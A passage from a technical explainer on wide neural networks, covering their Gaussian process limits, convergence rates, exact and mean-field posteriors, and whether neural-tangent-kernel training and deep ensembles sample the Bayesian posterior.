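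If the output weights are not independent, the output may not approach a Gaussian as the network gets wider. If all the output weights in the opening example are one shared random number a, the output is a times (w₁ + … + wₘ)x/√m. The second factor is exactly Gaussian with variance x², so the output is a product of two independent Gaussians. Its kurtosis is 9 at every width, whereas a Gaussian's is 3.

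Neal's argument requires the output weights to have finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian. For example, it covers weights of +1 or −1 chosen by coin tosses. It doesn't cover Cauchy weights, because the Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that its variance isn't finite. The average of m independent draws from a Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw. So if a network has Cauchy output weights, a hidden layer of m units with sign activation, and no output bias, and we divide the sum by m instead of √m, the output at any single input is exactly Cauchy at every width.

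The Cauchy and Gaussian distributions are both α-stable, with α = 1 and α = 2 respectively. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks whose output weights have α-stable distributions with α below 2. As width grows, these networks converge to an α-stable process, which is Gaussian once we fix its kernel, but the kernel stays random even at infinite width. A few hidden units can then dominate the output, and functions drawn from the process can have large jumps. In their experiments in one and two dimensions, this model predicted functions with jumps better than Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks did.

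A single narrow hidden layer can keep a network from approaching a Gaussian process, however wide the other layers are. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle, 2020) proves that if one hidden layer stays narrow while the others widen, the parts of the network before and after it each approach a Gaussian process, and the whole network approaches their composition, called a deep Gaussian process. With no activation function and a single unit in the narrow layer, the first part approaches h(x) = sx and the second g(h) = th, where s and t are independent standard normals. The whole network then approaches stx, the non-Gaussian function from the start of this section.

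A narrow layer also keeps a network's outputs dependent on one another. When all hidden layers become infinitely wide, the outputs are independent even though they use the same hidden units. In the bottleneck example, the outputs t₁sx and t₂sx are uncorrelated, but their squares have correlation 0.25 because both contain s². For ReLU networks, Agrawal and colleagues found that such dependence can persist through any number of wide layers after the bottleneck if the weight variance is in a certain range.

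### Convolutional, recurrent and attention networks

Many networks use the same weights in several places. A convolutional network applies each small filter at every position of an image, and a recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step. The terms in a later sum then depend on each other in more complicated ways than in a fully connected network. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) extends the Gaussian process limit to standard architectures with shared weights, as long as the weights of the final layer are independent of the rest. The width of a convolutional network is its number of channels, the number of different filters in a layer.

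The argument needs more care for attention layers, which replace the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The averaging weights are computed from scores, each a dot product of two vectors of length n, usually divided by √n. In a random network, such a score behaves like the sum (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)/√n from the opening example. It becomes Gaussian as n grows, but its variance does not shrink, so the averaging weights stay random. *Infinite attention* (2020) describes the resulting output of a single attention head as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances (a scale mixture).

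Dividing the dot product by n instead of √n restores the Gaussian limit. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) explains that every score then tends to zero. Equal scores give every position equal weight, which removes most of what attention does. Letting the number of heads grow also gives a Gaussian limit, because the output then sums many separate attention calculations.

### How fast the distribution approaches the limit

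Error bounds for finite networks usually use the Wasserstein distance. The quadratic Wasserstein distance between a network output X and a Gaussian process value Y is the smallest root mean square of X − Y over all ways of drawing the two together that give each its correct distribution. For two Gaussians with mean zero, it is the difference between their standard deviations. For outputs at n inputs, X − Y is a vector, and the root mean square is taken of its length.

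In the opening example at x = 1, the output has the same distribution as √S · Z, where S is the random kernel and Z is an independent standard normal. If the Gaussian process uses the same Z, the two outputs differ only because S fluctuates, and their root mean square difference is about 0.71/√m for m hidden units. The best pairing matches the two distributions quantile by quantile, which reduces the difference to about 0.61/m. With a hundred hidden units, the differences are 0.07 and 0.006. The second is much smaller because the kernel's upward and downward fluctuations, which have size 1/√m, largely cancel in the distribution of the output.

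Both rates appear in the literature. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) compares twelve bounds for networks with random weights, before any training or conditioning on data. The table lists some of these bounds, where m is the width and d is the number of input coordinates. The slope of a Lipschitz activation never exceeds some fixed limit.

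| What the bound compares | Hidden layers | Activation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at a fixed finite set of inputs | any number | Lipschitz | m^(−1/2) |
| The same, if the kernel matrix is invertible | any number | Lipschitz | m^(−1) |
| Whole functions on a sphere, mean-square error | 1 | polynomial | m^(−1/2) |
| Whole functions on a sphere, largest error | 1 | Lipschitz | m^(−q), with q just below 1/(8d − 2) |
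| Whole functions and their derivatives on a ball | any number | smooth | m^(−1/8) |
| Whole functions on any closed and bounded set, largest error | 1 | polynomial | m^(−1/2) |

Halving the bound requires doubling the width m if the bound shrinks as m^(−1), quadrupling it for m^(−1/2), and multiplying it by 256 for m^(−1/8). For Lipschitz activations on a sphere in ten dimensions, it requires multiplying the width by more than 10²³. These bounds are upper limits on the distance between a network and its Gaussian process, so the actual distance may be much smaller.

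The general m^(−1) rate requires an invertible kernel matrix. Wiederhold and colleagues report that the best general rate known for a singular matrix is m^(−1/2), though particular networks can do better. The opening example has a singular kernel matrix at two inputs, but its distance still shrinks as m^(−1) because both outputs come from the same random slope.

*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves a bound on the distance to the Gaussian process for networks that reuse weights. The bound is proportional to the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers, so the narrowest layer contributes the most. It covers recurrent networks and, under an extra condition on the kernel, attention with scores divided by n.

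They also drew 5,000 random networks at each of several widths and measured how quickly the output distribution approached its limit as width grew. The fitted exponents were −0.72 for a shallow fully connected network, −0.92 for a deep one, −0.80 for a residual network and −0.58 for a recurrent one. Sampling noise does not shrink with width, so at larger widths it makes convergence look slower than it is. The recurrent result is therefore weak evidence that recurrent networks converge more slowly.

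### Closeness at many inputs

The constants in the finite-input bounds depend on the number of inputs n. If the typical error at each input is e, the length of the error vector is e√n. Wiederhold and colleagues show that, under a condition on the kernel, the total distance is at most a constant times √(n/m), where m is the number of hidden units. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, √(n/m) is about 3.2, and the bound is nearly uninformative. With a million hidden units, it is 0.1. The network's width must grow in proportion to the number of inputs to keep the same guarantee.

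The condition requires the smallest positive eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to grow at least in proportion to n. Polynomial activations satisfy it on evenly spaced grids because they produce only polynomials of limited degree, which limits the rank of the matrix. For ReLU or tanh, the rank keeps increasing as we add inputs. Two inputs very close together have almost identical rows, which gives the matrix an eigenvalue close to zero. The bound divides by the square root of that eigenvalue, so it can become useless.

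The root-mean-square error per input is the total distance divided by √n. Under the same condition, it is at most a constant times 1/√m, however many inputs there are. Even when this average is small, the error can still be large at a few inputs.

### Convergence of the whole function

Convergence at every finite set of inputs does not guarantee convergence of the whole function. One counterexample is a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/m at a random place. The chance that the spike touches any of n fixed inputs is at most n/m. As m grows, the values at those inputs therefore converge to zero, but the maximum of the function is 1 for every m.

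The theorem of Matthews and colleagues applies to countable sets of inputs, so it does not cover properties such as continuity or the maximum over an interval. In *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (2021), Bracale, Favaro and colleagues proved that deep fully connected networks with Gaussian weights converge as whole functions to a continuous Gaussian process, under suitable assumptions on the activation. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence.

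For one hidden layer with a polynomial activation, Wiederhold and colleagues obtain the rate m^(−1/2) for the largest error over any closed and bounded set of inputs. They compare the network and the Gaussian process on a grid, using the error per input, and then refine the grid until its gaps vanish. The bound per input does not grow with the number of grid points, so refining the grid does not weaken it. A polynomial of limited degree cannot have a tall, narrow spike unless its mean-square size is large, so if the mean-square error is small, the largest error is small too. Neither step works in this form for ReLU or tanh, but they expect a modified argument to give a slower rate that worsens as the number of input coordinates increases.

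## Does the posterior of a wide network also become a Gaussian process?

The posterior of a wide network also becomes a Gaussian process, for a fixed dataset and a suitable likelihood. Convergence of the prior alone doesn't guarantee this, because the posterior depends most on the part of the prior that fits the data. If the data are unlikely under the prior, that part is in the tails, where a finite network's prior differs most from a Gaussian.

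Suppose we again use the network f(x) = (1/√m)(a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ)x, with standard normal weights, and observe y at x = 1 with noise variance 0.25. The limiting Gaussian process has prior variance 1 there, so its posterior mean is y/1.25. A finite network has a random kernel, whose value at x = 1 is S, the average of the squares wⱼ². Its posterior mean is the average of yS/(S + 0.25) over the posterior of S.

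| Hidden units | Posterior mean if y = 1 | Posterior mean if y = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 4.40 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 4.09 |
| Gaussian process | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Under the Gaussian process, an observation of 5 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The ten-unit network has heavier tails, so a large function value is more plausible and less of the observation counts as noise.

Without observation noise, a finite network's posterior may not exist. Suppose every hidden unit outputs +1 or −1, and coin tosses set the output weights to +1 or −1. With 100 units, the weighted sum is divided by √100, so the output is always a multiple of 0.2. The network therefore has no posterior given an observation of exactly 0.5, although the limiting Gaussian process does.

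### The convergence theorem

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the limiting process. Their conditions are:

- The dataset stays fixed as the network widens.
- The prior over functions converges weakly, meaning that the expectation of every bounded continuous quantity converges.
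- The likelihood depends on the parameters only through the outputs at the training inputs, and it is the same function of those outputs at every width.
- This function is bounded and continuous, and its average under the limiting prior is positive.

Regression with a fixed, positive noise variance and classification with a softmax, which turns outputs into class probabilities, both meet the conditions on the likelihood. Noise-free regression does not meet them, because the Gaussian likelihood becomes infinitely tall and narrow as the noise variance goes to zero.

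The proof is short. Let fₘ be the random function at width m, ℓ the likelihood and h any bounded continuous quantity. Bayes' rule gives

E[h(fₘ) | D] = E[h(fₘ) ℓ(fₘ)] / E[ℓ(fₘ)]

where both expectations on the right are under the prior. Since h and ℓ are bounded and continuous, so is their product. Weak convergence of the prior therefore makes the numerator and the denominator converge, and the ratio converges because the limit of the denominator is positive.

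This argument does not require the limit to be Gaussian. When the limiting prior is a Gaussian process, the limiting posterior is also a Gaussian process in regression with Gaussian noise, but not in classification.

Weak convergence does not guarantee that means and variances converge to those of the limit. For example, a variable that equals m with probability 1/m and is otherwise zero converges to zero as m grows, but its mean is always 1. Hron and colleagues therefore add a corollary for continuous functions h, including unbounded ones. If the prior expectation of |h| converges to a finite limit, the posterior expectation of h converges too.

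### Sampling the exact posterior

Matthews and colleagues had compared finite Bayesian networks with Gaussian processes and found very close agreement in some cases. Verifying that a sampler has reached a network's exact posterior is hard, so Hron and colleagues used rejection sampling, which is slow but exact. They drew all the parameters from the prior, ran the network on the training inputs, and kept the draw with probability exp(−squared error/2σ²).

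Their networks had three hidden layers and used the activation erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The data were a small one-dimensional regression set with noise variance 0.01. Of the two million proposals at each width, they accepted the following numbers.

| Width | Accepted draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 |
| 10 | 6,796 |
| 100 | 8,348 |
| 1,000 | 8,596 |

They compared the networks' posterior means and covariances at 100 evenly spaced inputs with those of the Gaussian process. The differences shrank as the networks got wider, and at the largest widths the two sets of predictions were indistinguishable on a plot.

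The acceptance rate also estimates the denominator in the proof. It rises from 0.16% to 0.43% and has nearly levelled off by width 100. The last two counts differ by 248, which is less than two standard errors. The method works only for small datasets, since a random network rarely fits many precise observations at once.

### How fast the posterior converges

In *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, Trevisan (2023) derived bounds on the posterior from bounds on the prior for bounded, Lipschitz likelihoods. Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan (2025) use a version of this lemma in *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks*. It states that the Wasserstein distance between the posteriors is at most a constant times the distance between the priors. The constant has the average likelihood under the prior in its denominator, so the guarantee is weaker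 when the data are unlikely under the prior.

According to *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (2026), earlier work showed that the posterior converges at a rate of 1/width in several distances, under suitable assumptions on the likelihood. The paper improves on this rate by replacing the Gaussian prior with an Edgeworth expansion, a Gaussian density with polynomial corrections for features such as excess kurtosis. The improvement holds in total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

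Caporali and colleagues study networks with an unknown variance that scales both the last layer's parameters and the observation noise. For a fixed variance, the limit is a Gaussian process. Averaging over an inverse-gamma distribution for the variance gives a Student-t process, which has heavier tails. They bound the distance between the posteriors of the network and the Student-t process by a constant divided by the square root of the narrowest hidden layer's width.

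The error bars here depend on the targets, unlike those of a Gaussian process with fixed settings. For example, suppose the inverse-gamma prior has shape 3 and scale 2, and there is one observation at an input where the kernel, before scaling by the unknown variance, equals 1. The posterior variance of the function there is 0.40 if the target is 0 and 0.45 if it is 1. In simulations with two hidden layers and widths from 1 to 128, the network posteriors approached the Student-t process more slowly than networks with a fixed variance approached their Gaussian process. Caporali and colleagues attribute this partly to larger constants in the bound and partly to their sampling procedure.

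Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study priors with dependent and possibly heavy-tailed weights. Under these priors, the kernel can stay random at infinite width. If the noise is Gaussian and the random kernel matrix is invertible, the limiting posterior is a mixture of Gaussians. The data also update the distribution of the kernel.

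With independent Gaussian weights, the kernel converges to the same constant under the prior and the posterior. For convolutional networks, *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) proves the stronger result that the exponential rate at which large deviations of the kernel become improbable is also the same for both. Both results assume a fixed dataset, and the kernel can behave differently if the dataset grows with the width.

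### Each weight stays close to its prior

In the example network, suppose m = 10,000 and we observe y = 2 at x = 1, again with noise variance 0.25. The observation changes the mean of the function value at x = 1 from 0 to 1.6 and its variance from 1 to 0.2, but none of the 20,000 weights changes much.

Given the hidden weights, the output weights are Gaussian. The mean of aⱼ moves from 0 to about 0.016wⱼ, and its variance falls from 1 to about 1 − 0.00008wⱼ². But the shifts all push the output in the same direction:

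(1/100)(0.016w₁² + … + 0.016wₘ²) ≈ (1/100) · 0.016 · 10,000 = 1.6

The fall in variance comes mostly from correlations between the aᵢ. Given the hidden weights, the covariance between aᵢ and aⱼ is about −0.00008wᵢwⱼ. Each covariance is tiny, but the variance of the output includes about 100 million such terms, which together reduce it by 0.8.

If we also average over the hidden weights, the mean of each aⱼ is exactly zero, because wⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative. The prediction of 1.6 then comes entirely from a correlation of about 0.016 between each aⱼ and its wⱼ.

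Hron and colleagues proved that, for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks, the posterior distribution of any fixed, finite set of parameters converges to the prior as the network widens. The output bias is an exception because it shifts the output by its full value at any width. If the weights include the factor 1/√m, instead of the network applying it separately, they shrink to zero under both the prior and the posterior.

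This result describes a few weights at a time. Drawing all 20,000 weights independently from their individual posterior distributions would give nearly the same distribution over functions as the prior.

### A change of variables for all the weights

Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, describe all the weights together and measure differences between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(Q, P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

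As the example network gets wider, the KL divergence from the prior over weights to the posterior approaches about 7.6, which equals the divergence between the Gaussian process prior and posterior over functions. So the joint posterior over all the weights does not converge to the prior, even though the posterior over any few of them does.

The change of variables removes this difference. Given the hidden weights, the posterior of the output weights is Gaussian with some mean μ and covariance Σ, as in any linear model. Hron and colleagues leave the hidden weights alone and replace the vector a of output weights by

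φ = Σ^(−1/2)(a − μ)

Both μ and Σ depend on the data and on the hidden weights. The new variables φ are independent standard normals at every width. The posterior density of the hidden weights is proportional to their prior density times the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process whose random kernel is determined by those weights. In a wide network this kernel is nearly constant, so the marginal likelihood is also nearly constant, and the posterior of the hidden weights is close to their prior.

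In the new variables, the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior therefore tends to zero. The theorem requires a linear output layer, Gaussian weights, Gaussian noise with positive variance, and a random kernel that converges both in probability and on average. We can draw an approximate posterior sample by drawing every variable from a standard normal and setting a = μ + Σ^(1/2)φ.

The same transformation helps methods that sample the posterior step by step. Hron and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. With 256 images and three hidden layers of 1,024 units, each step in the new variables yielded about 50 times as many independent samples as a step in the original weights. They found no benefit for a residual network trained on 10,240 images, many more than its number of channels.

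*Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti, 2024) applied the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson sampler to the transformed posterior. The sampler proposes moves that leave a standard normal distribution unchanged, and rejects some of them to correct for the difference between that distribution and the target. As the network widens, this difference vanishes and the acceptance probability tends to 1 for any step size.

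### Why wide mean-field posteriors return to the prior

Many practical methods approximate the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian, which has a separate mean and variance for each weight but no correlations. Variational inference chooses the member Q of this family that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(Q) = E_Q[log likelihood] − KL(Q, P)

where P is the prior. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the predictions of the best Q converge to those of the prior as the width grows. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, with a fixed dataset and Gaussian noise of constant variance. The activation must be Lipschitz and odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), as for tanh and erf. A final bias can still fit the average of the targets.

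**The divergence is bounded.** The prior is a mean-field Gaussian, so the best Q has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. In the example with y = 2, the expected log-likelihood under the prior is (4 + 1)/(2 · 0.25) = 10 below its highest possible value. Fitting the data better can therefore raise it by at most 10, so the best Q's KL divergence from the prior is at most 10 at every width.

**A bounded divergence barely moves the mean prediction.** Let αⱼ and βⱼ be the means of aⱼ and wⱼ under Q. Because the weights are independent, the mean prediction at x = 1 is

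μ = (α₁β₁ + … + αₘβₘ)/√m

The KL divergence is at least half the sum of the squares αⱼ² and βⱼ², and that half-sum is at least √m|μ|. If the KL divergence is at most 10, |μ| is therefore at most 10/√m, which is 0.1 with 10,000 hidden units. For a general odd activation, a hidden unit's average output is zero if its weights have mean zero. The Lipschitz condition limits how far small means can move that average from zero, so the mean prediction is again a sum of products of small numbers.

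Coker and colleagues prove a similar bound for the variance. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of each prediction. Once these are close to their prior values, moving Q away from the prior barely improves the expected log-likelihood, so Q's KL divergence from the prior tends to zero and the whole predictive distribution converges.

We can find the best Q exactly in the example. A positive mean prediction μ improves the fit by at most 8μ − 2μ² but adds a penalty of at least √m·μ. With m ≥ 64 hidden units, the penalty is always greater than the improvement, so the best mean prediction is exactly zero. The function value under the best Q has variance 0.89 with 64 units and 0.999 with 10,000, while the exact posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2.

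For Student-t and logistic likelihoods, Coker and colleagues prove that the mean and variance return to their prior values, but convergence of the whole distribution was only a conjecture. Their bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of observations N. With L hidden layers, the guarantee holds only if the width is much larger than N^(L+1), which is a million for one hidden layer and a thousand observations. Coker and colleagues call the bounds too loose for networks of ordinary width.

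In their experiments, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two observations, −1 and +1. Above a width of about 1,000, the fitted mean was within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. For tanh networks on two real regression datasets and several synthetic ones, test error rose with width. In an earlier version of the work, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021), the widest network's fitted means and variances were all near their prior values.

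The theorem does not extend to ReLU, because a ReLU unit has a positive average output even when its weights have mean zero. Raising the mean of every output weight by 1/√m increases the KL divergence by only 1/2 at any width, but it raises the mean prediction by a hidden unit's average output, which changes with x. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that follows this curve, and a ReLU network with about four million hidden units fitted it. A ReLU network of the same width stayed close to the prior on the two-observation dataset. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks generally fitted worse, but it was unclear whether they were approaching the prior.

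### Would correlations between the weights be enough?

Unlike a mean-field Gaussian, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent the correlation between aⱼ and wⱼ that produces the mean prediction in the exact posterior. In the example, giving every such pair a correlation of μ/√m produces a mean prediction of μ. The total KL divergence from the prior is then about μ²/2, however wide the network is. Balancing this divergence against the fit gives μ = 1.6, the correct mean.

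The variance would still be wrong. In the exact posterior, the covariance between aᵢ and aⱼ changes sign with wᵢwⱼ, but in a joint Gaussian it is the same for all values of the hidden weights. If the KL divergence is at most 10, no joint Gaussian over the weights can move the variance of the function value far from 1 in a very wide network. The best one therefore predicts a mean of 1.6 with a variance close to 1 instead of 0.2.

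The exact posterior over the weights is not Gaussian, although the distribution of its predictions is. The change of variables by Hron and colleagues accounts for this non-Gaussianity by recomputing the mean μ and covariance Σ for every draw of the hidden weights.

Some Gaussians over the weights give nearly the right predictions. If we fix the hidden weights at one random draw and use the exact Gaussian posterior for the output weights, the prediction has a mean close to 1.6 and a variance close to 0.2. But variational inference over all the weights would not return this solution, because the KL divergence is infinite when the hidden weights are fixed. Even if each hidden weight had a small variance instead, the divergence would grow in proportion to the width.

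## Does ordinary training give samples from that posterior?

Ordinary training generally does not give samples from the exact posterior. If we train many copies of a very wide network from independent random starting points, which is called a deep ensemble, their outputs follow a Gaussian process. But its mean and covariance usually differ from those of the exact posterior, because gradient descent weights the parameters differently from Bayes' rule.

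### Training a wide network is nearly linear

Suppose we minimise half the sum of squared errors by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let X be the training inputs, y the targets and fₜ the network's function at time t. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

dfₜ(x)/dt = −Θₜ(x, X) (fₜ(X) − y)

where Θₜ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at the current parameters. In a narrow network this equation is hard to solve because Θₜ changes as the parameters move. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that in a very wide network it stays nearly constant, which makes the equation linear.

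To see why, add an output bias c to the example network of the previous sections:

f(x) = c + sx, with s = (a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ)/√m

All the parameters start as independent standard normals, so the starting function has kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′, the NNGP kernel. The NTK is

Θ(x, x′) = 1 + [(w₁² + a₁²) + … + (wₘ² + aₘ²)] xx′/m ≈ 1 + 2xx′

The slope counts twice because training can change it through both the aⱼ and the wⱼ. Suppose m = 10,000 and the only observation, at x = 1, is 3 above the initial output. Training then raises the intercept by 1 and the slope by 2. Each aⱼ moves by only about 0.01wⱼ and each wⱼ by about 0.01aⱼ, so the NTK hardly changes.

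The theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes a fixed dataset, squared loss, an invertible NTK matrix and a small enough learning rate. Under these conditions, if every hidden layer has width n, the gap between the network and its linearisation at the starting parameters stays at most of order 1/√n throughout training. In their experiments the gap grew with the size of the dataset, so larger datasets needed wider networks.

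### The distribution of trained networks

Solving the linear equation gives the function at the end of training:

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + r(x)(y − f₀(X)), where r(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

The starting function f₀ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel K, and f∞ depends on it linearly. Over random starting points, f∞ is therefore a Gaussian process too, with

mean r(x)y

covariance K(x, x′) − r(x)K(X, x′) − K(x, X)r(x′)ᵀ + r(x)K(X, X)r(x′)ᵀ

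In the example, the prediction at x = 0 is

f∞(0) = c + (y − c − s)/3 = y/3 + (2c − s)/3

where c and s are the starting values. It has mean y/3 and variance 5/9. The exact NNGP posterior for a noise-free observation has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Bayes' rule divides the correction equally between the intercept and the slope, since they have the same prior variance, whereas gradient descent gives the slope two thirds of it.

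Suppose the trained networks are samples from the posterior of some other Gaussian process prior. Let this prior have variance A at x = 0, variance B at x = 1 and covariance C between the function values at those two points. It must be noise-free, because every trained network fits its target exactly.

- With the observation at x = 0, the trained networks have mean y and variance 1 at x = 1. This requires C/A = 1 and B − C²/A = 1.
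- With the observation at x = 1, they have mean y/3 and variance 5/9 at x = 0. This requires C/B = 1/3 and A − C²/B = 5/9.

The two conditions on the means give C = A and B = 3A. The first variance condition then gives A = 1/2, which makes the second variance 1/3 instead of 5/9, so no single prior works for both datasets. One could construct a prior to match either dataset alone, but it would depend on where the observation was going to be.

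Lee and colleagues note an exception when K and Θ are proportional, as in a network with no activation function and no biases. Without the bias c, the example has kernels K = xx′ and Θ = 2xx′, and its trained networks match the noise-free posterior.

They also trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 images. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training, and the final distribution differed noticeably from the NNGP posterior.

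### Training only the last layer

If we freeze the hidden weights at their random starting values, only the last layer contributes to the NTK, which then equals K. Replacing Θ with K reduces the formulas above to Gaussian process regression with kernel K and no observation noise. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is therefore an exact sample from the noise-free NNGP posterior. In the example, the slope and the intercept now change at the same speed, and the prediction at x = 0 is y/2 + (c − s)/2, with variance 1/2. The drawback is that the hidden layers learn nothing from the data.

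### Adding an untrained random function

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, train all the layers but change the starting function so that its kernel is Θ instead of K. They add to each network a random function that training leaves alone:

δ(x) = J(x, θ₀)θ*

θ₀ is the starting parameter vector, and θ* is a second, independent draw with its last-layer entries set to zero. In the wide limit, δ is a Gaussian process with kernel Θ − K, independent of f₀, so f₀ + δ has kernel Θ. Adding δ does not change the NTK, because δ has no trainable parameters. After training, the covariance is Θ(x, x′) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x′), which is the posterior covariance for a Gaussian process prior with kernel Θ.

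In the example, δ(x) = s′x, where s′ is another standard normal. The prediction at x = 0 is then y/3 + (2c − s − s′)/3, with variance 6/9.

| What we train | Mean at x = 0 | Variance at x = 0 | A posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | y/2 | 0.50 | Yes, with prior kernel K |
| All layers | y/3 | 0.56 | No |
| All layers, with δ added | y/3 | 0.67 | Yes, with prior kernel Θ |

He and colleagues prove that the variances always come in this order, though two of them may be equal. The repaired ensemble's prior is that of the linearised network with independent standard normal changes to all the parameters, so the ensemble does not sample the posterior of the original Bayesian network, whose prior kernel is K.

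The wider error bars helped when the test data differed from the training data. On flight-delay records, He and colleagues found that the repaired ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones for flights soon after the training period, but better for later flights. Repaired ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits made about 0.2% more errors on new digits than ordinary ones, but were much less confident on images of letters. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, the two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference in how well confidence tracked error.

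*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a method that needs less computation. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate a fixed random network and uses its squared error at a new input as a measure of uncertainty. In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble. If the target is instead a function like δ, the error is distributed like a sample from the NTK posterior minus the posterior mean. Adding the error to an estimate of that mean therefore gives a posterior sample, and a single network with many outputs gives many independent samples.

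### Training with observation noise

All these networks fit their targets exactly, which is a poor assumption for noisy data. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, add the penalty (β/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the loss, which discourages the parameters from moving away from their starting values. The trained network then becomes

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

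This is a Gaussian process posterior mean with noise variance β and prior mean f₀. Earlier work used the penalty and assumed that training stays close to linear. The existing proofs relied on the training error falling to zero, which does not happen with the penalty. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the gradient of the penalised loss falls to zero exponentially fast, and that the gap from the linearised network shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also describe a shifted network that replaces the random f₀ with any chosen prior mean, so training a single network gives the posterior mean.

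The penalty alone does not give an ensemble the correct variance. In the example with β = 0.25, the trained networks have variance 2 · (0.25/3.25)² = 0.012 at the observed input, but the NTK posterior variance there is 0.231. Adding δ raises the ensemble's variance only to 0.018. Most of the missing variance comes from noise in the target, so He and colleagues also give each network its own copy of the targets with fresh noise of variance β. This noise contributes 0.25 · (3/3.25)² = 0.213, which brings the total to 0.231.

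### How close are finite networks during training?

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance between a finite network during training and its limiting Gaussian process. The limit here is the distribution of ordinary trained networks, so the bound does not bring them any closer to a posterior. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, under these assumptions:

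- The weights start as independent standard normals, and training is gradient flow on squared loss.
- The NTK matrix at the training inputs is invertible in the infinite-width limit.
- The activation and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz, which includes tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU.
- The width is large enough compared with the size of the data and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix.

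At any one test input and any fixed time, the quadratic Wasserstein distance is then at most of order √(log(m)/m), so increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 reduces the bound by a factor of about 7. Before training, the distance shrinks as 1/m under similar conditions, and Mosig García and colleagues suspect that their rate can be improved.

The bound also has a term that grows with training time as t⁸, because the NTK matrix may be almost singular at rare starting points. This term stays negligible if t grows no faster than some power of the width, but the theorem does not cover training a fixed-width network indefinitely. In an experiment with sigmoid networks trained on one point, using 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, the measured distance fell as the width increased.

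### Can noise in gradient descent produce posterior samples?

The results so far treat the starting point as the only source of randomness in training. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, and with the right amount of noise the parameters eventually become samples from the posterior. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, because it computes each gradient on a random batch of data. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if its noise were equally strong in all directions and everywhere in parameter space. Neural networks do not meet this condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes the more limited proposal that SGD with a constant learning rate ends up moving around near an optimum, where suitable settings make the distribution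 of its positions approximate the posterior.

### Comparing the functions that SGD finds with the posterior

Even if SGD does not sample exactly from the posterior, it could still find each function with roughly its posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on binary classification of handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere.

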